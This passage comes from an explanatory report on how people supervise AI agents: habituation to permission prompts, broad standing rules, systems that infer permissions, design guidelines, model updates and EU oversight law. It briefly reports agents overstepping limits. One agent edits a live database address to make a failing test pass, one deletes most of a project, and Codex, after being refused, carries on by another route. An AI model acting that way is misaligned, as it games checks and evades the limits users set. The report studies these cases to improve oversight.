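In 34 of the 43 cases where people missed a silent error, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. People with more experience of AI agents did neither better nor worse, though long-term habituation should have made them worse. But the study had only 36 people, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

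One result suggests that attention fades quickly. When a silent error came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct task came in between, they fixed it in one of 11. A single success is very little evidence that an agent has become reliable, so it would not justify such a large drop in checking. But the second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

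The researchers had also interviewed 12 regular users of AI. These people checked less when little was at stake, when they were short of time, or when the AI had repeatedly done well. Some chose to check less, while others realised they were doing so only after something went wrong. One started checking more after an AI system cited an article that did not exist.

### What developers report

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% approved requests by default. A similar share, 31.8%, said they supervised an agent less once it had performed reliably, which sounds more like trust calibration.

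They also checked selectively, with 76.6% looking more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected requests. The formula predicts that people will save their attention for such cases. But someone who checks selectively can still habituate to requests that look routine.

Interviewees gave several reasons for paying less attention. One had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. This could be habituation, though a series of similar harmless requests is also evidence that the next one will be harmless. Another said they read nothing when work was due in three hours. The deadline made time scarcer, which raises k without any change in trust or in the response to the prompt. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than a lasting preference, which matters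 if a system uses them to decide future permissions.

The study relies on volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour. Since people habituate without noticing, some who said they read requests carefully may have stopped doing so.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers to compare how they review code with how they approve actions. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, which is not a significant difference. Code review cannot replace attention to actions, because a command can delete files or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

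The 61% includes anyone who often approves just one of the seven types of request without close review. A developer who does this for internet access but reads every deletion command would count, although she may be dividing her attention sensibly. Developers were most likely to skip close review of requests to access the internet and connected tools (36%), and least likely to skip it for requests to read passwords and other sensitive files (21%). That order is roughly what we would expect if developers were considering the consequences.

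Other answers are harder to explain as a sensible response to risk. Of the developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported less checking for six of the seven types of action.

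Some of these developers may have had other protection, such as confining the agent to a test environment. Yet those who were more worried about risks did not report using more safeguards. The survey questioned developers only once, so it cannot show whether anyone had become less careful, and it did not test whether the actions they approved were safe.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

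In Anthropic's usage data, as reported by Blockchain News, new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in roughly 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's summary, posted on CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*, is that people tend to stop reviewing each action and step in only when they need to.

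People who had stopped paying attention would probably interrupt less, so the data suggest that experienced users have partly changed how they supervise. But users who have turned off permission prompts have to interrupt to stop an action. Agents may also do more in each turn when they don't have to ask, which gives users more occasions to interrupt. Interruptions per turn could therefore rise even if users watched less closely.

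The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic offers another reason for the increase in automatic approval. Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so people who preferred more independence from the start may have changed the setting once they knew the product. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* adds that experienced users may take on more ambitious tasks while the product improves. People who reach 750 sessions are also likely to be the ones the agent worked well for, and they may have trusted it more from the beginning.

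Counting interruptions does not show whether users stop the agent at the right moments. A user who interrupts 9% of turns to change the wording of a message but lets a dangerous deletion run supervises worse than one who interrupts only to stop the deletion.

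## When repeated approvals become standing rules

Many products let users teach an agent through approvals as well as control individual actions. A user can turn a single "yes" into a standing rule, which is a stored permission or instruction that the agent applies to later cases without asking again. Some systems also infer such rules from a series of approvals. If the user was approving out of habit, the system learns a preference she doesn't hold.

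### Thirty approvals and one click

Coding agents often edit files with the command "sed -i", which changes text in a file directly and normally keeps no copy of the old version. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a prompt for approval to run such a command from OpenAI's coding agent Codex. One possible answer is "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i".

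Suppose a developer asks her agent to correct the spelling in her project's documentation.

1. The first prompt asks to replace a word in a help page. She reads the command, checks which file it will change, and approves it.
2. More prompts of the same kind follow. She reads the first few, but by the tenth she recognises the start of the command and just presses Enter.
3. The nineteenth command edits a settings file that another team also uses. She would have refused it an hour earlier, but she approves it without noticing. Nothing breaks.
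4. After the thirtieth approval, she clicks "don't ask again for sed -i". The agent stores a rule that allows every command beginning this way, on any file it can reach.
5. Two weeks later, the agent is trying to make a failing test pass. It uses "sed -i" to change the address of the live customer database in a file outside the project. She would have refused, but no prompt appears.

The last edit went through because the rule was much broader than anything she had knowingly approved. It would have covered the database file even if she had read all thirty commands. Her habit causes a separate problem in the third step, because a system that learned from her approvals would infer that she is happy for the agent to edit shared settings.

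What an approval shows about her preferences depends on how likely she was to refuse. Let r be the chance that she notices and refuses a command of a kind she objects to, and suppose she approves everything else. Each approval then multiplies the odds that she has no objection by

1 / (1 − r)

If r is 0.8, one approval multiplies the odds by 5. If r is 0.05, roughly the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught planted commands late in a session, thirty approvals together multiply the odds by 1/0.95³⁰, or about 4.7. Thirty reflexive clicks are slightly weaker evidence than one approval after careful reading. A system that counts approvals without estimating r will greatly overrate reflexive ones.

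### How common broad rules are

According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026 had written a rule allowing some shell commands, the typed instructions that can run programs and change files. Five per cent allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. It isn't clear whether these two figures are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one; otherwise, about half did.

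A larger group, 62% of users, had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. These figures come from Anthropic's announcement of its automated check and don't show how many users regretted their rules. A developer who runs the agent in a disposable test environment may have good reason to allow everything. When the automated check is on, Claude Code suspends rules broad enough to permit almost anything, but it keeps them in the settings file and applies them again when the user switches to another mode.

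Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, about agents misusing files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 a demonstrated attack and 83 a weakness with no demonstrated effect. The way users reviewed actions contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt had not given the user enough information to judge the action, and a few reports involved both.

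One user of Cursor, another coding tool, turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. As in the developer's case, a permission given for one job still applied during the next.

People mostly report what goes wrong, so the 80 cases do not show how often automatic approval leads to harm. The 31 cases matter for teaching because even an attentive user can give a misleading lesson. A prompt to run a program's setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. Rules based on the wording of commands have the same weakness. Zhong and colleagues point out that a rule against "rm", the usual deletion command, does not stop an agent from deleting the same file through Python.

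### Rules that people write in advance

People could instead write their rules before the agent starts, when no task is waiting. Ting Yan tested this in August 2026 in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In the study, 113 participants without professional software backgrounds supervised a scripted agent through a simulated day of email, travel and other errands. The agent's tasks required 11 of its 18 actions. The other seven went beyond the tasks and included reading private messages, buying a $25 airport lounge pass and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

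One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand, allowing eight and passing ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to each participant. The third group wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| | Approved every action | Automated review | Own rules |
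|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreaching actions approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |

After statistical adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action, with a margin of error from 8 to 32 points. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated review group, but that difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most necessary actions went ahead in all three groups. The rules reduced prompts by about 40% compared with approving every action, but did not reliably save time.

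The rules did worse mainly because most of them left the decision to the participants. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so 199 of the 245 overreaching actions came back to them as prompts, and they approved 133 of these. Only 15 actions went through automatically under an "allow" rule, while "never" rules blocked 31. If the participants had refused prompted actions as often as the first group did, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than that group did.

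The experiment does not show why they approved more. Haste is an unlikely reason, since they spent about nine seconds on each prompt, compared with about eight in the first group. They may have felt that their rules already protected them, or that choosing "ask" meant they were willing in principle. The people answering the prompts were also more lenient, because those who had chosen "never" did not see them, but this cannot explain the lower blocking rate, which includes the automatic refusals.

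Some approvals contradicted what the same people had said earlier. Before the simulated day, participants had judged examples of some of the actions. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" to an example later received a prompt for the matching overreaching action, and in 24 of those they approved it. A system that learned from these approvals would replace the earlier answers with their opposites, and the experiment cannot show which answers people would stand by.

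Participants in all three groups reported feeling about equally in control, so those with the weakest protection did not sense that anything was missing.

Some of the overreach in this experiment was welcome. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and all 31 people in the rules group who received a prompt for it approved. Excluding that call, the rules group approved 61% of overreaching actions, compared with 32% in the first group. The assignment was also flawed, because 19 of the 35 people in the rules group joined after Yan had begun placing all newcomers there. The gap was 25 points among the people assigned at random, so the late recruits did not create it. But participants did not risk their own money or messages, and the experiment simulated only one day, so it can't show whether people improve their rules with experience.

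### Systems that infer the rules

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) presents a coding agent meant to spare users from writing rules by learning when to ask for approval. For each proposed action, a small statistical model, logistic regression, combines 13 facts into a score between 0 and 1. These facts include the size of the change, whether it affects security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. In the published demonstration, the agent goes ahead silently if the score is above 0.90, goes ahead but marks the action for later inspection if it is between 0.20 and 0.90, and asks if it is below 0.20.

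After each decision, the model adjusts its weights. In the standard method, each weight w changes by

η(y − s)x

where x is the fact that the weight applies to, s is the score, y is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and η sets the size of the steps. A careful approval and a reflexive one both count as y = 1. When the score is 0.95, an approval moves the weights by 0.05ηx and a refusal moves them by 0.95ηx in the other direction, which is 19 times as far. But at that score the agent no longer asks, so the developer has no prompt to refuse. She can still correct the result afterwards or withdraw the permission, provided that she notices the problem.

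Hedwig also infers that a developer wants fewer interruptions if she approves at least 90% of the time. The average Claude Code user approves 97% of prompts, so she would meet this threshold whether or not she read them. However, Hedwig also records how carefully developers review changes, and could in principle use this to give less weight to hurried approvals.

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig with two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive. They gave it 20 decisions from one developer or the other, repeated three times, and had it carry out two small programming tasks with 11 changes to files. A language model judged that the cautious developer would want to review four of the changes. Hedwig asked about six, including all four. For the permissive developer, it asked about four changes, although the model judged that none needed review.

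The test shows that the mechanism can respond to different histories. The invented decisions followed each developer's preferences exactly, so the test could not show what Hedwig would learn from someone who clicks "yes" without reading. Shukla and colleagues ran each condition only once and call the evaluation illustrative. They say the next step is a study with real users.

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used real people's answers about hypothetical situations. They asked 205 people to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which personal data it could share for tasks such as booking a flight. Participants could answer "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never share". The researchers trained and tested their system only on the "always" and "never" answers. These are better training data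 than ordinary approvals because the person has said outright that the answer should apply in future.

The system infers preferences in two ways. A language model predicts the user's next decision from their earlier ones and from details such as age and attitude to privacy. A second program, which works like a film recommender, finds people who have made similar choices and passes its most confident predictions to the language model. Together they predicted 85.1% of the decisions correctly. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the system answered only if it was highly confident, but it then answered 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user.

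About 69% of the decisions in the data were "always share", so a program that granted every request would have been right that often. The system was right 66.9% of the time without any of the person's earlier decisions and 77.7% of the time with decisions from one to four earlier tasks, so most of its value came from learning about the individual. It still granted 15.2% of the requests that people had said they would never allow.

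Its accuracy was lowest for some of the most sensitive data. It correctly predicted 59.1% of decisions about payment details and all decisions about hobbies. Most of its mistakes on payment details involved refusing requests the person would have allowed, which causes the user some inconvenience but doesn't expose the data.

Accuracy here means matching what people chose, so a perfectly accurate system would also share unnecessary data whenever they did. Participants' choices were often poor by the researchers' own standard. They agreed to share unnecessary data 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the task needed it, and 38% of the time when they correctly judged that it didn't.

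### Whether behaviour shows what people want

The main argument for learning from behaviour is that people are bad at setting rules in advance. Yan's participants were unwilling or unable to settle most questions beforehand, even for private data, where a "never" rule would have blocked only overreach. Shukla and colleagues argue that developers often discover how much oversight they want only by working with an agent. Of the 21 software engineers they surveyed, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones, a preference that is hard to express as a list of permitted commands. Wu and colleagues found that many people make consistent choices within one area of life, so a few decisions can predict others. In entertainment, about 85% of participants either allowed or refused every request.

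The main argument against turning repeated approvals into standing rules, made by Salerno and colleagues, is that people also approve requests when they are tired or short of time. In their survey, 22.4% of practitioners said they refused blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time. If the requests are harmless, these people may approve nearly all of them even after reading each one carefully. A system like Hedwig could then ask them less often, which is the opposite of what they want.

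Refusals are usually better evidence than approvals. Someone who clicks from habit nearly always clicks "yes", so a "no" suggests that the user was paying attention. But it can be unclear whether a refusal rules out one command or a whole approach, and a system that learns only to avoid the command may look for another way to get the same result. A practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on with the work in some other way. The practitioner could not tell whether the new method respected the limits they had tried to set.

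A compromise is for the system to propose a rule based on the user's behaviour and ask the user to confirm it. If someone has repeatedly approved messages to one colleague, Yan suggests, the system could propose a rule for that colleague and keep asking about new recipients. For the developer, a similar rule would allow "sed -i" only on files in the documentation folder. That would have stopped the edit to the database file, even if she had confirmed the rule as carelessly as she approved the commands. Narrow rules can still give the wrong result. Yan describes Janus, a research system whose assistant turns a single decision into a broader rule. In tests with simulated users, a rule that suited one case did not always suit a later one.

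People also need a way to take permissions back. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems along with five commercial agents, found that most of the commercial agents let users control permissions they had already given, but few of the systems in the research literature let users edit or revoke them. The developer could have removed her rule at any time in the two weeks before the agent changed the database address, but nothing would have reminded her that it existed.

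## Published design guidelines and how far they have been tested

A developer who has forgotten that she granted a broad permission needs a product that shows her what she has allowed and lets her change it. Published guidelines give designers this kind of advice. Researchers have tested whether designers understand the main guidelines and whether users like products that follow them, but these tests did not measure reliance.

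### From 168 recommendations to 18

Amershi and colleagues began with 168 recommendations from companies, articles and research papers. They grouped these into 35 concepts and kept 20, dropping any that were too vague, too specific to one kind of product or not about AI. Eleven members of the team then each spent an hour looking for examples in AI products. They merged or removed guidelines they rarely saw in use, split others so that each covered a single action, and ended up with 18.

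This process favoured advice that someone can check by looking at a screen. The team dropped "be especially conservative in the beginning" because nobody had found an example of it, and left out Horvitz's principle of weighing costs, benefits and uncertainty, which developers have to apply inside the model. But the tenant's mail filter hid her landlord's message because of a threshold inside the model, which she could not have seen on her screen.

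For the main test, 49 people with experience in interface design or research examined 20 popular products, such as a route planner and a photo organiser. They looked for places where each product followed or broke each guideline. The researchers collected 785 usable answers: 313 where a product followed a guideline, 277 where it broke one, 89 in between, and 106 where the participant thought the guideline didn't apply. Participants found examples of every guideline in most of the ten product categories. The team then reworded nine guidelines that had caused confusion, and a panel of 11 experts preferred the new wording for eight of them.

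The test shows that designers can understand the guidelines and apply them to many kinds of product. It could not show whether following them improves reliance, because nobody measured which outputs users accepted. One participant found it hard to judge in a single session whether a product updates cautiously, since those changes happen over weeks or months.

### Which product people say they would prefer

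Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, studied users rather than designers. They ran a separate online survey for each guideline, with 1,300 people in all. Each person read about two invented office products, one that followed the guideline and one that broke it. Some people read that both products worked well "most of the time", and others read that both worked well only "sometimes". Participants rated each product and then chose between them.

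Sixteen of the surveys worked and produced 1,043 usable responses. Overall, 87% of participants preferred the product that followed the guideline. The share ranged from 61% for the guideline on showing information relevant to the user's current task to 98% for the one on explaining what the system did.

The other two surveys failed because participants did not see the difference the researchers intended. One survey tested the guideline closest to appropriate reliance, which is to make clear how well the system works. It described one product as offering designs "you might like" and the other as offering designs "you will like". Of 60 participants, 22 could not tell the descriptions apart, and another 20 noticed the wording but did not take it as a sign of how well the product worked. Yet in the 2019 test, a design professional had cited a music service's phrase "we think you'll like" as a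 clear example of this guideline. Designers may think they have warned users about errors when most users have not noticed a warning.

Eight of the guidelines deal with control and teaching. The most relevant evidence on cautious updating comes from *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), which found that a more accurate model can lead to worse decisions. The examples in the table are from Li and colleagues' surveys.

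| Guideline | What a designer might do | Share who preferred it | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy dismissal | Add a button that closes unwanted slide designs | 92% | Horvitz recommended it but did not test its effect |
| Easy correction | Let people edit a suggested layout | 93% | Dietvorst and colleagues: more people use a good model. Sele and Chugunova: people often correct the wrong outputs |
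| Learning from behaviour | Suggest layouts like those the user chose before | 82% | Wu, Yang and colleagues: past choices help predict later ones, but people often choose poorly |
| Cautious adaptation | Change part of a menu instead of all of it | 81% | Bansal and colleagues: an update that brought new errors led to worse results |
| Granular feedback | Let people rate a single suggested chart | 91% | Honeycutt and colleagues: correcting errors lowered trust in one experiment, with no significant effect in three others |
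| Showing consequences | Explain what pressing "Like" will change | No valid result | Kulesza and colleagues: part of a design that needed fewer labels |
| Global controls | Let people mark a contact whose mail always counts as important | 89% | Yan: people who wrote their own rules blocked less overreach |
| Notice of changes | Tell people when the mail program starts sorting differently | 90% | Li and colleagues: may help only if people read the notice |

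Microsoft's training page *Use guidelines for human-AI interaction* tells designers that letting people dismiss and correct errors "fosters trust". The surveys support this. Being able to edit a layout accounted for about 20% of the variation in trust and about 32% of the variation in how much people felt in control.

Some of the same results suggest that this trust can be misplaced. In the survey on explanations, participants trusted the product that offered an explanation more than the one that did not, even though they never saw what the explanation said. Li and colleagues warn that this could lead people to trust a system too much.

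Learning from behaviour raised people's intention to use the product more when it worked well only "sometimes" than when it was more reliable. *Measuring User Experience Inclusivity in Human-AI Interaction via Five User Problem-Solving Styles* (2021), which draws on the same data, notes that this was the only guideline whose effect depended substantially on how well the AI worked. Users may have expected the product to improve as it learned. If it didn't improve, the guideline would have encouraged them to use a poor product.

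One participant preferred the mail program without the setting for important contacts. With no assurance that it would work, they expected it to fail and would have watched it more closely. This is only one comment, but it describes one way an extra control could weaken supervision.

Participants judged written descriptions, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot replace using a product over time. Comparing two products side by side also makes a missing button more obvious than it would be in daily use.

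### Learning against predictability

A product can break one guideline by following another. One participant in the 2019 test had been looking at tennis balls in an online shop. After they clicked once on a camera, all the recommendations changed to electronics. The shop followed the guideline to learn from behaviour but broke the one to adapt cautiously. Another participant had the opposite complaint about a navigation app, which never learned that they preferred to avoid a congested highway.

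The café owner's forecasting program faces the same choice. Suppose it updates its forecast for Thursdays every week with the rule

new forecast = old forecast + η × (actual sales − old forecast)

where η is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast it learns. It forecasts 120 sandwiches, a coach party arrives, and she sells 160. If η is 0.5, it will forecast 140 for next Thursday, when she will probably sell 120 again. If η is 0.05, it will forecast 122, which is much better. But suppose the extra customers came from a new office next door and will be back every week. The slow program will then need 14 weeks to get even halfway to the right number.

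No single learning rate suits both situations, and the program can't determine from past sales alone which one it is in. The owner knows, so the designer could let her mark a day as unusual. The program could also show her the effect of what it learned ("next Thursday's forecast is now 140") and let her undo it. Amershi and colleagues point out that showing consequences is difficult when a complex model learns from behaviour, because designers may struggle to convey what a single action will change.

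### When a better model leads to worse decisions

Updates from the maker cause a related problem. Users learn from experience where a system tends to fail, and a new version may fail somewhere else. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a program to predict which patients will return to hospital. The program is right 95% of the time, and she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The maker replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. She doesn't know this, so she may make wrong decisions about them.

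They tested the idea with a game in which online workers judged whether objects were defective. An AI called Marvin suggested an answer, and the worker could accept it or press "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, and its errors followed a pattern, such as failing on blue squares, that workers could learn from the results.

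Halfway through the 150 objects, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers, all its remaining errors fell within the old pattern, for example only on small blue squares. For others, Marvin also made errors on objects it used to get right. Workers did better after the first kind of update, but after the second they did worse than workers whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn a new pattern.

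The payments show why. Suppose a worker has learned the old pattern perfectly. She accepts Marvin's answer on the 80 objects in every 100 that it gets right and computes the answers for the other 20.

| | Marvin's accuracy | Her earnings per 100 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80% | $3.20 |
| After it, with errors only within the old pattern and her habits unchanged | 85% | $3.20 |
| After it, with every error outside the old pattern and her habits unchanged | 85% | $0.20 |
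| After it, once she has learned the new pattern | 85% | $3.40 |
| After it, if she accepts every answer | 85% | $1.00 |

In the third row, she still accepts 80 answers, but 15 of them are now wrong, so she earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents. The update has turned her habits from appropriate reliance into overreliance. Compared with no update, she loses 3 cents on each object she handles with her old habits and gains 0.2 cents on each one she handles after learning the new pattern. She therefore has to handle 15 objects after learning the pattern to make up for each one she handled with her old habits.

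Even the harmless update doesn't help her until she finds out where Marvin has improved. A change notice that only announces better accuracy would therefore be of little use to her, because she needs to know which kinds of object Marvin now gets right or wrong.

Bansal and colleagues measure how well a new version preserves users' experience with a compatibility score:

C = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

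In the third row of the table, C is 65/80, or about 0.81. The researchers also simulated updates to programs that predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. They trained one version of each program on 200 examples and the next on 5,000. The new versions performed better, but their compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. Most real updates probably add proportionally less data, so they may change the programs less.

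Developers can train a new model to be compatible with the old one. Ordinary training reduces a loss L, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are. Bansal and colleagues minimise L + λD instead, where D is the new model's loss on only the examples that the old model got right, and λ sets the weight given to D. With λ = 1, those examples count twice. In their tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little drop in performance, but a high compatibility score could require a noticeable drop.

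A new error introduced by an update matters most to the people who rely on the system in the cases where the error occurs. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) therefore explores tailoring updates to individual users. The gains varied widely between users.

Language models make compatibility harder to measure, because their outputs can change even when nobody has updated them. *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (Weisz, He and colleagues, 2024) calls this "generative variability". Suppose a model always answers half of a set of questions correctly, and answers each of the others correctly 60% of the time, at random. If a developer asks every question twice, the model will get about 80% right the first time. It will get about 85% of those right again, since (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.36) / 0.8 = 0.85, so its compatibility with itself is 0.85. To find out what an update has changed,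 the developer would have to ask each question many times and compare how often each version answers it correctly.

Bansal and colleagues found that people learned Marvin's error pattern more easily when it involved few features and no randomness.

Wording that users have learned to rely on may also stop working after an update. In Tsuchida and colleagues' test of coding agents, adding a reason to a rule made one model follow it more often and another less often. The test compared different models rather than versions of one, but developers should still recheck wording that has worked for them when the model changes.

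### The cost of asking for feedback

A system can learn from feedback whether a sale was unusual or an error matters, but someone has to give that feedback. The 91% of participants who preferred a product with a feedback option were free to ignore it, so the result doesn't show how they would react to being asked questions twenty times a day. Constant questions annoyed people who taught robots in earlier experiments, and correcting errors can lower trust.

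Designers can limit the effort by having the program ask only when the answer is likely to matter. The café program might ask about a Thursday with 40 extra sales, but not about one with three. This extends Horvitz's reasoning about when to interrupt from actions to lessons.

Asking for feedback also creates expectations. In the survey, 21 of 66 participants thought that a product with a feedback option would learn and adapt to them. If the product collects ratings only for the company's reports, these users will wait for an improvement that won't happen. A designer who asks for feedback should therefore show users its effect or tell them when to expect one.

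### What Google and IBM add

Google's People + AI Guidebook has a chapter on feedback and control. It advises teams to collect feedback that can improve the model, to tell users how and when that feedback will help them, and to let them opt out. It also advises teams to help users calibrate their trust, so that users know when to use their own judgement. Of Microsoft's guidelines, only the one on how well the system works comes as close to addressing appropriate reliance.

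*A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (2020) compared guidelines from Microsoft, Google and Apple and found that only Microsoft had explained how it developed and evaluated its own. *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (2023), by Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues, examined how practitioners use Google's guidebook. They used it for design problems, and also for teaching, communicating between teams and writing their own internal guides. They wanted more help with the earliest stage, when a team decides what to build. This stage matters because better feedback controls can't fix a product that tries to predict something unpredictable.

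Weisz and colleagues at IBM argue that these older guidelines fit generative AI poorly. For example, Google's advice on weighing false positives against false negatives makes sense for a spam filter but has no clear meaning for a drafted letter. They propose six principles, including designing for appropriate trust and reliance. Strategies for this one include explaining what the system does well and badly, showing the sources behind an output, and adding friction to slow people down at important moments so that they think before accepting something.

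Designers can add friction that makes it harder to accept an output without thinking and still follow Microsoft's guidelines on efficiency, which call for making outputs easy to dismiss or correct. But friction at every step would become another routine that people click through.

Another of their strategies is to generate several outputs, which the product can either show to the user or keep hidden while it selects one. This choice affects how users rely on the product. A user who asks when a law took effect and sees three different dates knows to check, but she gets no such warning if the product shows her only one of them. Agreement between outputs is weaker evidence of accuracy than disagreement is of error, since a model can make the same mistake three times.

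Weisz and colleagues also suggest that explanations may matter less when a person only wants a good result. This is reasonable for a birthday poem, which they can judge by reading it. But a summary of medical research can read well and still be wrong, so the reader needs a way to check it. Cohoon recommends that such a summary include quotations and links to the papers, and that an agent that has analysed data plot some of the results.

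Weisz and colleagues developed their principles through a literature review, feedback from designers, comparison with existing products and use by two design teams. As with Microsoft's guidelines, this work shows that designers can apply the principles, but not that people who use the resulting products accept fewer wrong outputs.

### A legal duty to make oversight possible

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act turns some of this advice into law for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

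These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an EU amendment that took effect that July postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

The right to override corresponds to the guideline on easy correction. As with adjustable forecasts, people can use it to make good outputs worse. The duty on automation bias goes further than Microsoft's list, but people who know about a risk may not act on it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the programmers missed most of the silent errors in the first round despite a warning.

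An overseer who has a clear display, an override button, a stop button and a warning about automation bias might still approve most of the system's mistakes. Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for effective oversight but sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A company that wants to know whether its oversight works will have to measure the share its overseers catch.

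## Design measures against inattentive approval

A company that finds its overseers approving most planted errors can ask them fewer questions, ask clearer ones, make them think before they answer, or have software answer the routine ones. Most of these measures work by changing one of the four quantities that determine whether a request is worth reading: the chance that it is dangerous (p), the chance that reading it reveals the danger (c), the loss if a dangerous request is approved (L), and the effort of reading it (k).

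Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined which controls 21 agent products offered in April 2026. Sixteen let users limit where the agent could act, 15 asked for approval as it worked, and 14 accepted rules written in advance. They judged that none of these controls gives strong protection with little effort from the user. The counts don't measure how many errors users catch.

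### Asking less often

Suppose an agent asks the user to approve 200 actions a day, and one of them is dangerous. Reading each request for 30 seconds takes 100 minutes. If the product asks only about the 20 riskiest actions, the reading takes ten minutes and one request in 20 is dangerous, so the user has more reason to pay attention. The product has to pick well, though, because nobody will see a dangerous request that it leaves out.

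Some products match their safeguards to the risk of the task. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI designed its Operator agent to ask the user before taking actions with real-world consequences, to require the user's active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and to decline some high-risk tasks.

Another option is to have the user approve a whole plan before the agent starts. Claude Code's users reject many of the plans they see, but that does not show whether they reject the bad ones. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an assistant based on GPT-3.5, a much older model than those in current agents. The assistant drafted plans for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight, in a simulated environment. Three plans were sound and three were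 flawed. One flawed plan put two currency trades in a single step, and the assistant left out one of them because it turned each step into one action.

Of the people who could read the plans but not change them, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan and 81% to 97% trusted each sound one, so their approval was almost no evidence that a plan would work. Participants who could edit the plans judged them no more accurately on average. Their edits improved the plan for the currency trades but made all three sound plans worse, and average quality fell from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 on a five-point scale.

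Some participants also supervised the assistant step by step as it carried out the plan. This helped most with a trip to Japan, for which the plan was sound but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Approving the plan could not have prevented that error, because the assistant made it afterwards. With supervision, the share of correct results on this task rose from 3–6% to 22–23%. Across all six tasks, 56% of results were correct when people took part in both stages and 54% when they took part in neither, which is not a significant difference. Taking part increased people's mental load.

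A compromise between one approval at the start and one at every step is to pause at a few chosen points. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people use commercial agents. When the final result was wrong, people typically went back through the steps until they found the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from there. If i is the last step the user has verified and the next check comes after step j, the expected time to finish the task is

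T(i, j) = C + P × T*(j) + Σ Q(m) × [D(m) + F + R(m) + T*(m − 1)]

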